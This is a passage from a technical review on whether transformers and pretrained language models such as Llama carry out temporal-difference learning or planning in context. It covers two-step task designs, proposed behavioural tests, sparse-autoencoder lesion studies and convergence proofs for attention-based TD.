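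The learner that uses the last result as a cue responds only to the previous trial, whereas a planner's choices reflect many earlier ones, so a regression on earlier trials can tell them apart. The latent-state learner accumulates evidence much as the planner does, and in the simplified version of the task the two earned about the same reward. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish them by fitting each model to the other's choices, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. They warn that real experiments usually have far less data, and that a subject's strategy is unlikely to match any fitted model exactly. A network can play as many trials as the researcher's budget allows, so too little data is less of a problem than fitting a set of models that leaves out the network's actual strategy.

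The objection is less serious for Daw and colleagues' participants. They had little time to form such habits, and the experimenters had told them that each symbol mostly led to one of the rooms, but not which one. It is much more serious for the recurrent network of 2016, because the transitions were the same in every training episode and only two arrangements of the rewards were possible. After a single win in a room, the odds are nine to one that it is the good one. The network could have stored in its weights which symbol to pick under each arrangement and used its memory only to work out which arrangement it faced. Its choices therefore fit a Bayesian account at least as well as a planning account, and the researchers who trained it noted that other interpretations were possible.

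*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique of a language model fine-tuned on people's choices, lists incremental learning from reward, a mechanism that uses the transition structure, and a memory among the requirements for an agent doing the two-step task. But the latent-state learner earns as much reward as the planner without a model of where its actions lead, so success on the task doesn't show that an agent has one.

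The usual mixture of planning and model-free learning may be the wrong description even of people's choices. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model propose equations for two-step choices, using data from 548 people. They scored the equations with BIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). On participants held out from the search, the best sets of equations averaged about 221, compared with 255 for a simplified version of the usual mixture and 258 for a purely model-free learner. The mixture can therefore beat the model-free learner and still be far from the best description, which is a reason for caution when it fits a network's choices.

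### Repairs to the two-step task

Planning gains almost no extra reward in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choices on 50%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same over a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness, and then designed a version in which planning does increase reward. Training a network on reward in the original task therefore puts little pressure on it to learn to plan.

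Akam and colleagues increased the advantage of planning by making the task more predictable. Each symbol led to its usual room 80% of the time, and each room had one option. One room gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. The model-free learner also began to show the interaction between reward and transition, although its updates ignored transitions.

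A learner that already strongly prefers the better symbol usually picks it, and that symbol is the one most likely to produce a win after a common transition or a loss after a rare one. Those results therefore tend to follow choices the learner would have repeated anyway, which creates a false signal of planning. Adding a term to the regression for whether the choice was the better one removes this signal. The recurrent network's rooms differed even more, with win rates of 90% and 10%, so its analysis was open to the same error. The error probably doesn't explain its result, because a learner that ignores transitions would still repeat a choice more often after a win, and the network showed only the planner's pattern.

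Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, occasionally reversed the transitions as well as the rewards to block the habits based on richer states. A win in the blue room then no longer implies which symbol to pick, because that depends on where the symbols currently lead. Mice behaved very differently when the transitions were fixed, which suggests that they used different strategies in the two versions. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which a cue announces each reversal.

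Reversals also change what a planner should do, because it has to keep learning the transitions. In the worked trial, the rare transition to the blue room is evidence that left now leads there. If the planner moves its estimate 20% of the way towards what it just saw, the chance it assigns to left leading to blue rises from 0.30 to 0.44. The value of left rises from 0.575 to 0.61, and the advantage of switching shrinks from 0.10 to 0.065. With a 50% step, that advantage nearly disappears. In the mouse experiment, the interaction on the previous trial was indistinguishable from zero over 230,237 trials, and the mice tended to repeat choices that had led to a common transition. Simulated planners that learned the transitions showed a similar tendency and a weak interaction. CogBench's score measures only the interaction, so it would understate planning by a language model that had to infer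 the transitions from its record.

### In-context TD also switches

These repairs help separate planning from habit, but not from in-context TD. The model-free learners above use each trial once, but in-context TD uses the whole record at every layer. With per-state averaging, its first layer estimates each room's reward, and its second layer values each symbol by averaging the values of the rooms it has led to. A win in the blue room raises the value of right more than the value of left, as long as the rooms were about equally good before. So a two-layer network that runs TD will switch after a rewarded rare transition. Finding the planner's pattern in a transformer is evidence against Monte Carlo averaging, but not against TD.

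Other designs change one thing at a time. They can all use the small maze from the planning example, where going left from X leads to A and then G, and going right leads to B and then H. The reward comes on leaving G or H, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each test gives the agent a record, then puts it at X to see which way it goes.

### Changing the rewards

The record begins with five trips along each route, with a reward of 1 at G and 0 at H. The agent is then placed directly at each end of the maze, 15 times at G and 15 times at H, and the reward is now 0 at G and 1 at H. The agent has not been back to X since the change.

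A Monte Carlo learner has only the old returns from X, so it values left at 0.81 and right at 0, and goes left. A planner that averages everything it has seen estimates a reward of 0.25 at G and 0.75 at H. It values left at 0.20 and right at 0.61, and goes right. A successor representation gives the same values, since its table is still correct. In-context TD with per-state averaging needs three layers to carry the rewards back to X, and its values then match the planner's. With one or two layers, it values both directions at zero.

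The second phase needs to be long enough for a planner to form a preference between G and H. After only five visits to each end, the planner would estimate 0.5 for both, and a researcher might mistake its lack of preference for a failure to plan.

The Bayesian prediction depends on the training tasks. If rewards often changed partway through a training record, a Bayesian learner might switch after one or two surprising visits. If they never changed, it may treat the payouts as random and average them, or its prior may give the record zero probability. A network that fails this test may have learned that rewards don't change. Training it on tasks with changing rewards rules out that explanation, but the network could then learn a special rule for such changes.

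### Changing the routes

The first phase is the same, but in the second the agent starts 15 times each at A and B and finds that A now leads to H and B to G. The rewards don't change. A planner estimates that A leads to G on a quarter of visits, values left at 0.20 and right at 0.61, and goes right. In-context TD with three layers does the same, and Monte Carlo again goes left.

Running this test alongside the previous one helps detect a successor representation. A network that relies on a table stored during the first phase would adjust to new rewards but not to new routes, so it would still send the agent left here. But a transformer keeps the old transitions in its input, and with enough layers it could rebuild the table from the whole record and go right. Passing both tests therefore rules out only a successor representation that the network stored early and never updated.

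### Exploring before any reward appears

Latent learning is the psychologists' term for what an animal learns about a maze before it finds any reward there. To test a network for latent learning, the experimenter starts the record with five unrewarded trips along each route, then places the agent at G, where it receives a reward of 1.

A Monte Carlo learner has no preference at X, since every return from there was 0. A planner, in-context TD with three layers and an agent with a successor representation all prefer left. But if they average all six visits to G, they estimate its reward at 1/6, so left is worth 0.135 more than right. With $\beta = 5$, they would go left 66% of the time, and a researcher would need many runs to distinguish that from chance. Several rewarded visits would make the test clearer. A Bayesian learner trained on tasks where rewards often appeared late would go left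 after one rewarded visit.

In animals, the result is evidence of a stored map, because the maze is no longer in front of the animal when it chooses. A transformer still has the complete record of its exploration when it reaches X, so it could do all the computation then. Success would show that the network can use unrewarded experience, but not that it built a model while exploring.

### Joining fragments

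In this task, no episode in the prompt shows a complete route from X to G or H. In some episodes the agent goes from X to A or from X to B, and the experimenter then moves it elsewhere. In others it starts at A and reaches G, which gives a reward of 1, or starts at B and reaches H, which gives no reward. The prompt has to make clear that the agent was moved, because otherwise a planner would count A as a state where episodes sometimes end.

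No reward followed a visit to X, so Monte Carlo gives no preference. A planner combines the two fragments and goes left, as does in-context TD with three layers. A successor representation learned in one pass depends on the order of the fragments. If the agent saw A lead to G first, the row for A already includes G when the agent later travels from X to A, so the row for X also includes G. In the reverse order, the row for X includes nothing beyond A. Presenting the fragments in both orders is therefore an easy additional test.

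A Bayesian learner might infer more than its recorded experience shows, as Fang and Rajan's transformer did when it took shortcuts through grids. Connecting places at random prevents the network from relying on a familiar layout, and lengthening the chains of fragments tests how far back it can carry a reward. In-context TD and a planner that looks up one step per layer have the same limit on that distance.

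### The predictions side by side

A planner and in-context TD agree on all these tests if the network is deep enough, so separating them requires a different manipulation. One option is to add irrelevant transitions to the record, because the construction of Wang and colleagues divides each update by the number of transitions. Suppose a state has one recorded step, which leads without reward or discounting to a state already valued correctly at 0.75. With nine transitions in the record and a learning rate of 1, ten layers raise the first state's estimate from 0 to 0.52. Adding nine transitions from an unrelated maze lowers that result to 0.33. A planner's estimate is 0.75 in both cases. TD with per-state averaging would also be unaffected, so the test can detect the linear construction but can't rule out TD in general.

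In the table, "depth" marks predictions that depend on the number of layers or on whether the network reworks old entries, and "prior" marks predictions that depend on the training tasks. The TD column gives predictions for in-context TD that rereads the record, with per-state averaging in every row but the last. Left and right are the choices at X.

| Test | TD | Monte Carlo | Model-based | Successor representation | Bayesian |
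|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task, after a rare transition and a win | switches (depth) | repeats | switches | switches | switches (prior) |
| Rewards change: G stops paying, H starts | right (depth) | left | right | right | right (prior) |
| Routes change: A now leads to H, B to G | right (depth) | left | right | left (depth) | right (prior) |
| Exploration first, then a reward at G | left (depth) | no preference | left | left | left (prior) |
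| Fragments that join X to G | left (depth) | no preference | left | left if A to G came first (depth) | left (prior) |
| Unrelated transitions added | estimate falls (depth) | no change | no change | no change | no change (prior) |

Monte Carlo is the easiest account to reject, because it differs from both in-context TD and the planner in each of the first five rows. The Bayesian account is the hardest to test this way, because a suitable prior can produce almost any choice. The order and reward-replacement tests avoid that problem by checking properties that hold for every prior.

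### Two problems with testing language models

The two-step task is well known, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Binz and Schulz generated their records by program, so GPT-3 couldn't have memorised the right answers, but a model can still recall the strategy from papers explaining that a planner should switch after a win that follows a rare transition. Psych-101 contains transcripts of people playing the task for use as training data, and a model that has learned to imitate those people would show a mixture of planning and habit whatever algorithm it uses. A new cover story makes the model less likely to recognise the task, and reversing the transition probabilities halfway through makes the memorised strategy fail, because the transition that used to be rare is now common.

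The prompt may also give away the structure that the model is supposed to infer. In a typical line of the CogBench prompt, the player boards the spaceship to planet Y, arrives at planet X and receives treasures. A reader who wants to return to planet X can choose the spaceship to planet X by its name, without counting transitions. Daw and colleagues' participants had to discover for themselves which symbol led where. The CogBench score may therefore measure reading comprehension as much as model-based learning.

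Neutral ship names would help separate a model that learns the transitions in context from one that relies on the names. Suppose the ships are called P and Q, and each favours one planet 70% of the time. If four of five trips on P end at the same planet, the odds are about 13 to 1 that P favours it. A model that learns the transitions in context should therefore start to switch after rare wins only once it has made several trips, while a model that relies on informative names can do so from the second round. The names can also be made misleading, so that the ship named for planet Y usually lands on planet X. A model that learns from the record would then reverse its choices as the evidence accumulates, while one that follows the names would keep boarding the wrong ship.

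## Interventions inside large language models

Besides testing a language model with misleading ship names, researchers who have its weights can read its activations while it plays and change them to see whether its choices change. Most evidence of this kind about large pretrained models comes from one study of Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights that Meta pretrained on ordinary text.

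### How a sparse autoencoder works

Llama has 80 layers, and each one produces a vector of 8,192 numbers at every token. A search for TD errors among those 655,360 numbers would turn up many matches by chance. A single number also tends to help represent several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that translates such a vector into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing. An encoder $f$ computes an activity for every feature from the vector $h$, the function $\sigma$ replaces negative activities with zero, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the vector from what is left. Training minimises

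$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\tilde h\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\sigma(f(h))\|_1^2, \qquad \tilde h = g(\sigma(f(h))).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most features to zero, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

To test a feature, researchers set its activity to zero, rebuild the activation vector and put it back into the model, which they call a lesion. The rebuilt vector is never a perfect copy, even with every feature left on, so the fair comparison is with a lesion of another feature rather than with the untouched model.

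### Three tasks in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, first tested Llama on a deterministic version of the two-step task. In each episode, Llama chose Left or Right, which took it to a state called apple or orange, and then chose again to earn points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It earned clearly more than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

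The researchers fitted three models to Llama's choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). Q-learning, which bootstraps from the best next action, scored 2,729. A learner that uses only immediate reward scored 2,864, and a model that repeats frequent past choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing. Q-learning fit only slightly better than the reward-only learner. It gave a typical choice a probability of 55% or 63%, depending on whether the fit includes the random opening episodes, and the reward-only learner gave it about 1.5 percentage points less.

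They then trained an autoencoder for each block on 18,000 activation vectors, including some from runs in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, because such changes should produce large TD errors. One feature in block 34 correlated 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner and jumped at the same surprising moments. When this feature was switched off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature in that block with the weakest correlation to the TD error did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also weakened the match between activations in later blocks and the learner's value estimates.

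In the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. They gave Llama the record of each agent's moves and rewards and asked it to predict the next move. Its predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones. They then switched off four features from block 40 onwards, each of which had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error. This made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while control lesions hardly affected them.

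The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words generated by a random walk on a hidden graph with 15 nodes in three communities, and had to predict the next word. Each node had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama averaged 24.3%. TD errors can also train a successor representation, so Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with one trained this way and with a table of counted transitions. The best correlations were 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the transition table. For the corresponding error signals, the best correlations were 0.60 with the TD error and 0.18 with surprise, which measures how unlikely the next word was given the counted transitions.

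They then switched off the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error. Next-word accuracy fell to 18.9%, a loss of about 30% of Llama's advantage over guessing among the 15 nodes. They report no control lesion for this task. The match with the TD error also recovered quickly in later blocks, so Llama apparently has other ways to obtain the signal.

### The published version

In the conference version of the paper, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played the two-step task as well as Llama, but both had features that correlated with values and TD errors to a similar degree. The results on the grid and the graph matched closely. The replications covered behaviour and correlations, but the lesions were done only in Llama, and nobody outside the group seems to have repeated them.

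A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply look up which actions had worked. The researchers tested a form of episodic control, a learner that favours whatever action it took in the current state during its best episode. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better in the two-step task, but the two learners made very similar predictions in the 5-by-5 grid. In a 7-by-7 grid with a new starting square in each episode, the episodic-control learner stayed near chance while Llama still predicted the agent's moves well.

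This makes pure repetition of one remembered episode unlikely. But a planner can also handle new starting squares, and the researchers didn't test a planner.

### What the lesions leave open

In the two-step variant, the first choice never earns points directly, so the reward-only learner always values Left and Right equally and predicts each with probability one half. Any learner that connects the first choice with the later points should beat it, whether it averages returns, plans or bootstraps. The fit therefore shows that Llama takes delayed reward into account, but not how.

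A planner would have been a natural model to compare here, because the transitions and rewards are fixed. After one trip that ends with 9 points, a planner can calculate that route's value, while a Q-learner with the researchers' learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate only a tenth of the way there. The early choices in each run could distinguish the two, although the random opening episodes remove some of that evidence.

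The grid has a different problem because a square's value is almost a linear function of its distance from the goal. With the researchers' rewards and discount factor of 0.99, the value is 1 for a square next to the goal, about 0 for a square two steps away and about −1 for a square three steps away. The prompt gives every square's coordinates, so a model with prior knowledge of grids could compute the distance without learning any values from reward. Fang's small navigation network did something similar when it used angle to head towards the reward. Representing a Q-learner's estimates would also help a model predict that learner's actions, just as representing a chess player's plans might help it predict the player's moves. Finding such estimates in Llama would therefore not show that it uses Q-learning for its own choices.

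The graph result depends on how the comparison treats the current node. A successor representation counts the present visit, so a node's column has its largest entry when the walk is at that node. The transition table has a zero there, because no node leads to itself. For this graph and a discount factor of 0.99, a feature that only marked the current word would correlate about −0.16 with the transition table and 0.59 with the fully learned successor representation, close to the 0.62 that Demircan and colleagues found. Llama must carry the current word forward to predict the next one, so it probably has such features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard autoencoders often recover features that are specific to a token, noisy or very local.

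Other findings from the graph task are harder to explain this way. The researchers could decode which nodes were bottlenecks (nodes that link two communities), although predicting the next word doesn't require this information. Two-dimensional maps of Llama's activations also came to resemble the graph. But a model that counts transitions and looks several steps ahead would also contain this information, since repeated look-ahead with the transition table adds up to the successor representation.

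The control lesions were not very demanding. A feature with almost no correlation with the TD error may be nearly inactive, in which case switching it off changes little whatever it represents. In the two-step task, the error at the end of an episode is the points received minus the points expected, so it is closely related to how good the outcome was, which is information that every learner that uses reward needs. A stricter control would be to switch off an equally active feature that tracks the points and check whether the damage is similar.

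*How's it going?* suggests that a general signal for good and bad outcomes is a serious alternative to a TD error. A group at New York University trained language models in a maze, rewarding or punishing them for reaching particular emotionally neutral emoji. This training changed the weights, so it is not in-context learning. The direction in activation space that separated rewarded from punished moves also separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and its activity was higher on correct answers to maths questions than on wrong ones. Pushing activations along this direction changed the sentiment and confidence of models that had never seen the maze, so it apparently formed during pretraining. A signal like that would rise after pleasant surprises and fall after unpleasant ones. It could easily correlate at 0.58 with a TD error, since that correlation accounts for only about a third of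 the variation.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task and each block, so they can't tell whether the feature in block 34 during the two-step task is related to the one in block 64 during the graph task. They also didn't trace the circuit that produces the features. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Llama represents something like a prediction error and that some of its behaviour depends on it. It doesn't establish the algorithm's individual steps, whereas the linear-attention experiments found a match weight by weight.

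### Value neurons and solving maths problems

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that some neurons in language models predict value and others predict TD errors. A neuron here is one coordinate of the residual stream. The state is a partly written answer, and the reward is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value is the model's chance of getting the problem right.

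They trained a probe to predict this value from a single layer, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe kept its accuracy with fewer than 1% of the neurons. Before the model had written anything, the probe could predict moderately well which problems the model would solve. It scored 0.67 on average, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe that read the whole layer scored 0.60.

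Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model that had received extra reinforcement learning on maths, solved 75.2% of a set of 500 maths problems. When the researchers set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero, it solved between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on which of four early layers they chose. When they zeroed random neurons instead, it solved 74.6% on average. Zeroing the top value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected factual recall, which the researchers take as a hint that these neurons are specific to reward.

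Answer length could also explain that difference, since recalling a fact takes a few tokens and solving a maths problem takes hundreds. If a lesion caused an error that ruins the answer on 0.2% of tokens, a 500-token solution would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, while a short answer would almost always contain none. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary and name two possible confounds. Different training runs of the probe might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. They thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

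To find the prediction-error neurons, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph and let it finish the answer several times. If 3 of 10 attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the paragraph's TD error was about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the success rate changed by more than 0.3. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the estimated errors. When they used the best probe to pick the next paragraph from four candidates, accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for a random pick.

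The study of these neurons doesn't test in-context reinforcement learning, because the input contains no record of past rewards and the model receives nothing while it answers that corrects an earlier estimate. The researchers used TD learning to train the first probe and success rates over repeated attempts to build the targets for the second, but those methods are part of the probes rather than the model. The study shows that a language model's activations contain a forecast of its own success. An in-context learner might use such a forecast, but nobody has tested whether the same neurons respond when a reward appears in the prompt.

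### An error signal that the model doesn't use

A signal can be present in activations, and even respond to editing, without having the causal role that its content suggests. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports an example in Llama models, from a study of grammar without rewards. English verbs such as "give" allow two word orders, "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her", and each verb is used more often in one of them. After reading one order, both people and language models become more likely to use it again. The effect is stronger when the order was unexpected for that verb, as expected if the reader learns from prediction errors.

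Zhou and colleagues summarised the effect of reading such sentences as a vector, by averaging activations at the verb, and added it to the model's activations on a fresh sentence. From layer 15 of Llama-2-13B onwards, the vector shifted the model towards the order it had come from. To edit a graded quantity inside the vector, they fitted a regression that predicts the quantity from a compressed version $z$ of the vector, then made the smallest change that moves the prediction from $\hat y$ to a chosen target $y^*$:

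$$\Delta z = \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\|\beta\|^2}\,\beta.$$

$\beta$ holds the regression weights. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the target is 0.5 above the current prediction, the first coordinate increases by 0.06 and the second by 0.08, which raises the prediction by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

This method could reverse the influence of a verb's preference, remove the differences between verbs, or edit an error signal, defined as the verb's preference for the "to her" order minus 1 if the sentence had that order and minus 0 if it did not. From layer 15 the edits shifted the model's choices by graded amounts in the predicted directions. But without any editing, the vectors did not produce the stronger effect for unexpected sentences that is the mark of learning from errors. The model does show this effect when it reads the sentences themselves. So the vectors contained an error signal, but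 later computation didn't use it as one.

Zhou and colleagues caution that their error variable largely reflects which order the sentence had, and that vectors from other positions might behave differently. The gap between what can be read from activations and what a model uses also appears outside grammar. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game with X and O. Its activations had an axis that showed whose turn it was, but pushing them along that axis did not by itself determine the move.

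The lesions in Llama are more valuable evidence than the correlations, because a lesion at least shows that something depends on the feature. An editing experiment also needs a quantitative prediction. If any change in behaviour after pushing activations along a direction counts as success, a signal that the model never uses as an error can pass the test.

### Writing in a value

The accounts of in-context reinforcement learning predict different effects from changing the value of one state inside the network. Suppose the prompt shows ten visits to state X on which the agent went left. Eight led to state A and two to C, while going right always led to B. The discount factor is 0.9. A researcher uses the editing method above to raise the value of A by 1, keeps it there in all later layers, and measures how much the model now prefers left at X.

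A planner multiplies the change by the chance of reaching A and by the discount factor, so the value of choosing left should rise by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. In-context TD with per-state averaging approaches the same value layer by layer. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rise is 0.36 after one layer, 0.54 after two and 0.63 after three. A Monte Carlo learner averages the returns that followed visits to X. Those returns haven't changed, so its preference at X should stay the same.

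| Account | Value of left at X | Value of right at X |
|---|---|---|
| TD, learning rate 0.5 | up 0.36 in the next layer, then towards 0.72 | no change |
| Model-based | up 0.72 at the next lookup | no change |
| Monte Carlo | no change | no change |
| Successor representation | no change | no change |
| Bayesian | depends on the training tasks | can change |
| General good-or-bad signal | shifts, whatever the chance of reaching A | shifts too |

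A successor representation computes values from expected future visits and rewards, and does not use a stored value for A. If the researcher instead raises the expected reward on leaving A by 1, the value of left should rise by 0.72, which distinguishes this learner from a Monte Carlo learner. A Bayesian learner might update its beliefs about places that have no connection with A. If exactly one of A and B gave a high reward in every training task, evidence that A's reward is high implies that B's is low, so the value of right should fall.

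The location of an edit's effects matters as much as their size. In the linear-attention construction, no position stores the value of A, so the equivalent edit has to change the TD errors, raising them by 0.9 at each of the eight steps into A and lowering them by 1 at each step out of A. If Llama runs something similar, raising the value of A should change its TD-like features only at those steps. Planning gives no reason to expect this pattern. But if the TD learning rate is 1, the first layer already gives the full 0.72, and only the errors at past transitions could distinguish the two methods.

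Nobody knows the scale on which a language model's activations represent value, so ratios of effects are safer to compare than absolute sizes. If the prompt shows two steps to A instead of eight, the effect on left should drop from 0.72 to 0.18, a quarter of its size, under both TD and planning. There is no reason to expect a general good-or-bad signal to follow that ratio. The effect should also be proportional to the size of the edit, at least within the range of values that occur naturally.

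The researcher first needs to show that the edited direction represents the value of A. One way is to offer the model a choice between entering A and taking a fixed number of points. If raising the value of A doesn't make the model enter A more often, then a lack of change at X is not evidence of Monte Carlo learning. The regression should also use prompts with shuffled state names and coordinates, and states with the same immediate reward but different expected future rewards. Otherwise it may find a direction for the last reward, the distance or the state's name. The researcher can also compare the results with those of an equal-sized edit to a state that X never leads to, and an edit in a random direction.

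Prompt order also matters, because Llama's causal mask lets an edit affect only later positions. The steps from X to A should therefore come after the first mentions of A. Otherwise, the edit can change the value of X only through the query at X. The network might also recompute the value of A and overwrite the edit, so the researcher should repeat the test at several blocks. The Llama study already had most of the necessary tools, but no published experiment seems to have run this test on a large model.

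### One algorithm, a mixture or none

The evidence for a single algorithm best supports a modest claim. In three tasks, Llama has features that track a prediction error more closely than several simpler quantities, and removing them hurts its performance. A TD learner would have such features, so the study makes the TD account more likely. But the researchers didn't fit a planner or an average of returns to the two-step choices, and the lesions would probably harm both. To test whether the same mechanism handles all three tasks, researchers could train one autoencoder on all of them, check whether the same features appear, and then repeat the lesions in Gemma and Qwen.

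A mixture of strategies fits these results at least as well as a single algorithm does. Llama's activations correlate with immediate rewards as well as Q-values, and in the graph task they also correlate with the transition table. Demircan and colleagues note that the fit is imperfect and suggest adding a tendency to repeat past choices, which pretrained language models often have. A pair of lesions with opposite effects would be evidence for separate strategies. For example, one might stop Llama from adjusting to changed rewards but not to changed routes, while the other did the reverse. Researchers have found separate circuits of this kind in small transformers trained on Markov chains, but in large models they have looked for features that match one chosen algorithm.

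Some behaviour fits none of the textbook accounts in their usual form. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models slot-machine problems in which the actions had meaningful names. Informative names made the models explore less, which helped when the names matched the rewards and severely hurt performance when they didn't. Negative rewards also led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. The textbook accounts can explain the effect of negative rewards, because a learner that starts every machine at a value of 0 will prefer untried machines to ones that have paid −0.5. The effect of names is harder to explain, because a learner that uses only the record of actions and rewards would ignore them.

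A Bayesian could treat a name as prior evidence, but its influence should then fade with experience. If a name counts for as much as ten plays, its weight falls to 9% after 100 real plays. A name that still misled the model after several hundred plays would also count against the Bayesian account. In *Reward Is Enough*, language models improved over successive attempts even when the same model supplied the rewards, so some of the gain must come from the model's own judgement of what a good answer looks like. The activation studies all used tasks with neutral labels and external rewards, so they have not examined how the model combines text and reward.

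## How far the linear-attention results extend to large pretrained models

Lesion experiments in Llama suggest that a pretrained model represents something like a prediction error, but the weight-by-weight evidence for temporal-difference (TD) updates comes from linear networks with a few layers. Those networks differ from a deployed language model in their attention mechanism, their input, the number of updates they can make and how they were trained. Recent proofs account for some of the differences in architecture, but for hardly any of the difference in training.

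### Softmax attention

In the linear-attention network of Wang and colleagues, which performs one TD update per layer, match scores can be negative, which lets the network subtract the estimate for the current state from the discounted estimate for the next one. Softmax weights can't do this subtraction because they are positive and add up to one. The network in *Beyond Linear Attention* does it elsewhere in the layer.

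Each column of the prompt holds the features of one state $S_{k-1}$, the reward $R_k$ that followed, and two memory entries that start at zero. One entry is for the estimated value of that state, the other for the discounted estimate of the next state. The matrix that reads out the columns combines reward, next-state estimate and current estimate with the signs plus, plus and minus, which gives the TD error $\delta_k$. Softmax attention averages these errors, and every column adds the average to the estimate for its own state:

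$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n} K(S_{k-1},s)\,\delta_k^{(l)}, \qquad K(S_{k-1},s)=\frac{e^{\phi(s)^\top\phi(S_{k-1})}}{\sum_{m} e^{\phi(s)^\top\phi(S_{m-1})}}.$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $K$ is the attention weight that state $s$ gives to a past visit. If each state's features match only themselves, the weights are spread evenly over the past visits to $s$, and the update is TD with per-state averaging. Unrelated transitions in the record then have almost no effect, whereas in the linear version they dilute every update.

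The estimate for the next state is in the next column. In each layer, a fixed shift with no trainable weights copies every column's new estimate, multiplied by the discount factor, into the column before it. Without the shift, the next-state entry would stay at zero and the network would learn only the average immediate reward of each state. The shift resembles a module used in video networks, but ordinary language models don't have one.

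It also moves information from a later position to an earlier one, which the causal mask of a language model blocks. A language model could instead look back one step when it reads a new state and store the whole transition at that later position. Small transformers trained on Markov chains learn a similar one-step look back. But the estimates at that position would still use only earlier transitions. Repeating the record in the prompt would help, because tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first.

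### How much blurring the proof allows

*Beyond Linear Attention* proves that the estimates converge to the true values if every state gives enough of its attention to visits to itself. In the limit of a long record, that share must exceed

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the share must be at least 95%, which leaves at most 5% for all the other states together. Suppose a state is equally dissimilar to all the others. If it makes up a tenth of the record, its match score with itself must be about 5.1 higher than with the others. If it makes up a thousandth, the difference must be about 9.9.

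The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Take the two states from the earlier worked example, where the agent goes from X to Y without reward and from Y to X with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. The true values are 2/3 and 4/3. If X and Y each put 60% of their attention on their own transition, which is below the 75% that the condition requires, the estimates still converge to the true values. The error in the difference between the two estimates shrinks by 30% per layer. At 50%, both states receive the same correction in every layer, and both estimates settle at 1.

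Researchers usually describe states by features so that experience with one state can inform the estimate for a similar one. The theorem covers only networks that generalize very little between states. A language model may well represent "room 12" and "room 13" by similar vectors, and no one has measured whether its attention separates such names sharply enough for the theorem to apply.

The guaranteed convergence can be slow. For a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem's guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer. After 80 layers, the number in Llama 3 70B, the bound is still more than 1.6% of the starting error, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the context grows.

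The training experiment used a transformer whose three layers shared weights, trained on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, the standard test problem from the linear experiments. The readout developed the signs plus, plus and minus, and the matrix of match scores became sharply diagonal. The signs appeared only after attention had become fairly concentrated. But the setup blocked weights that would overwrite the features or rewards, and the matrices shown come from the training step that most closely matched the construction. So the experiment shows that training reaches the TD solution, but less clearly that it stays there.

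According to a separate theorem, these weights minimise the pretraining loss if the context length goes to infinity first and the depth afterwards. The bound for finite networks includes a term proportional to $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$ for $L$ layers and $n$ transitions. With a discount factor of 0.9, this expression is about $1{,}800/n$ at three layers and 18 billion divided by $n$ at ten, so the ten-layer bound is useless for any context a model could read.

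*One for All* proves a similar result for non-linear attention, with two attention heads per layer and one fixed set of weights for all tasks. In the network of Mo and colleagues, softmax only selects among the next actions, and the TD update is still linear. If each state has a single best next action, the difference from Q-learning shrinks exponentially with the ratio of the gap between the best and second-best action to the temperature. With a gap of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the exponential factor is about 0.007.

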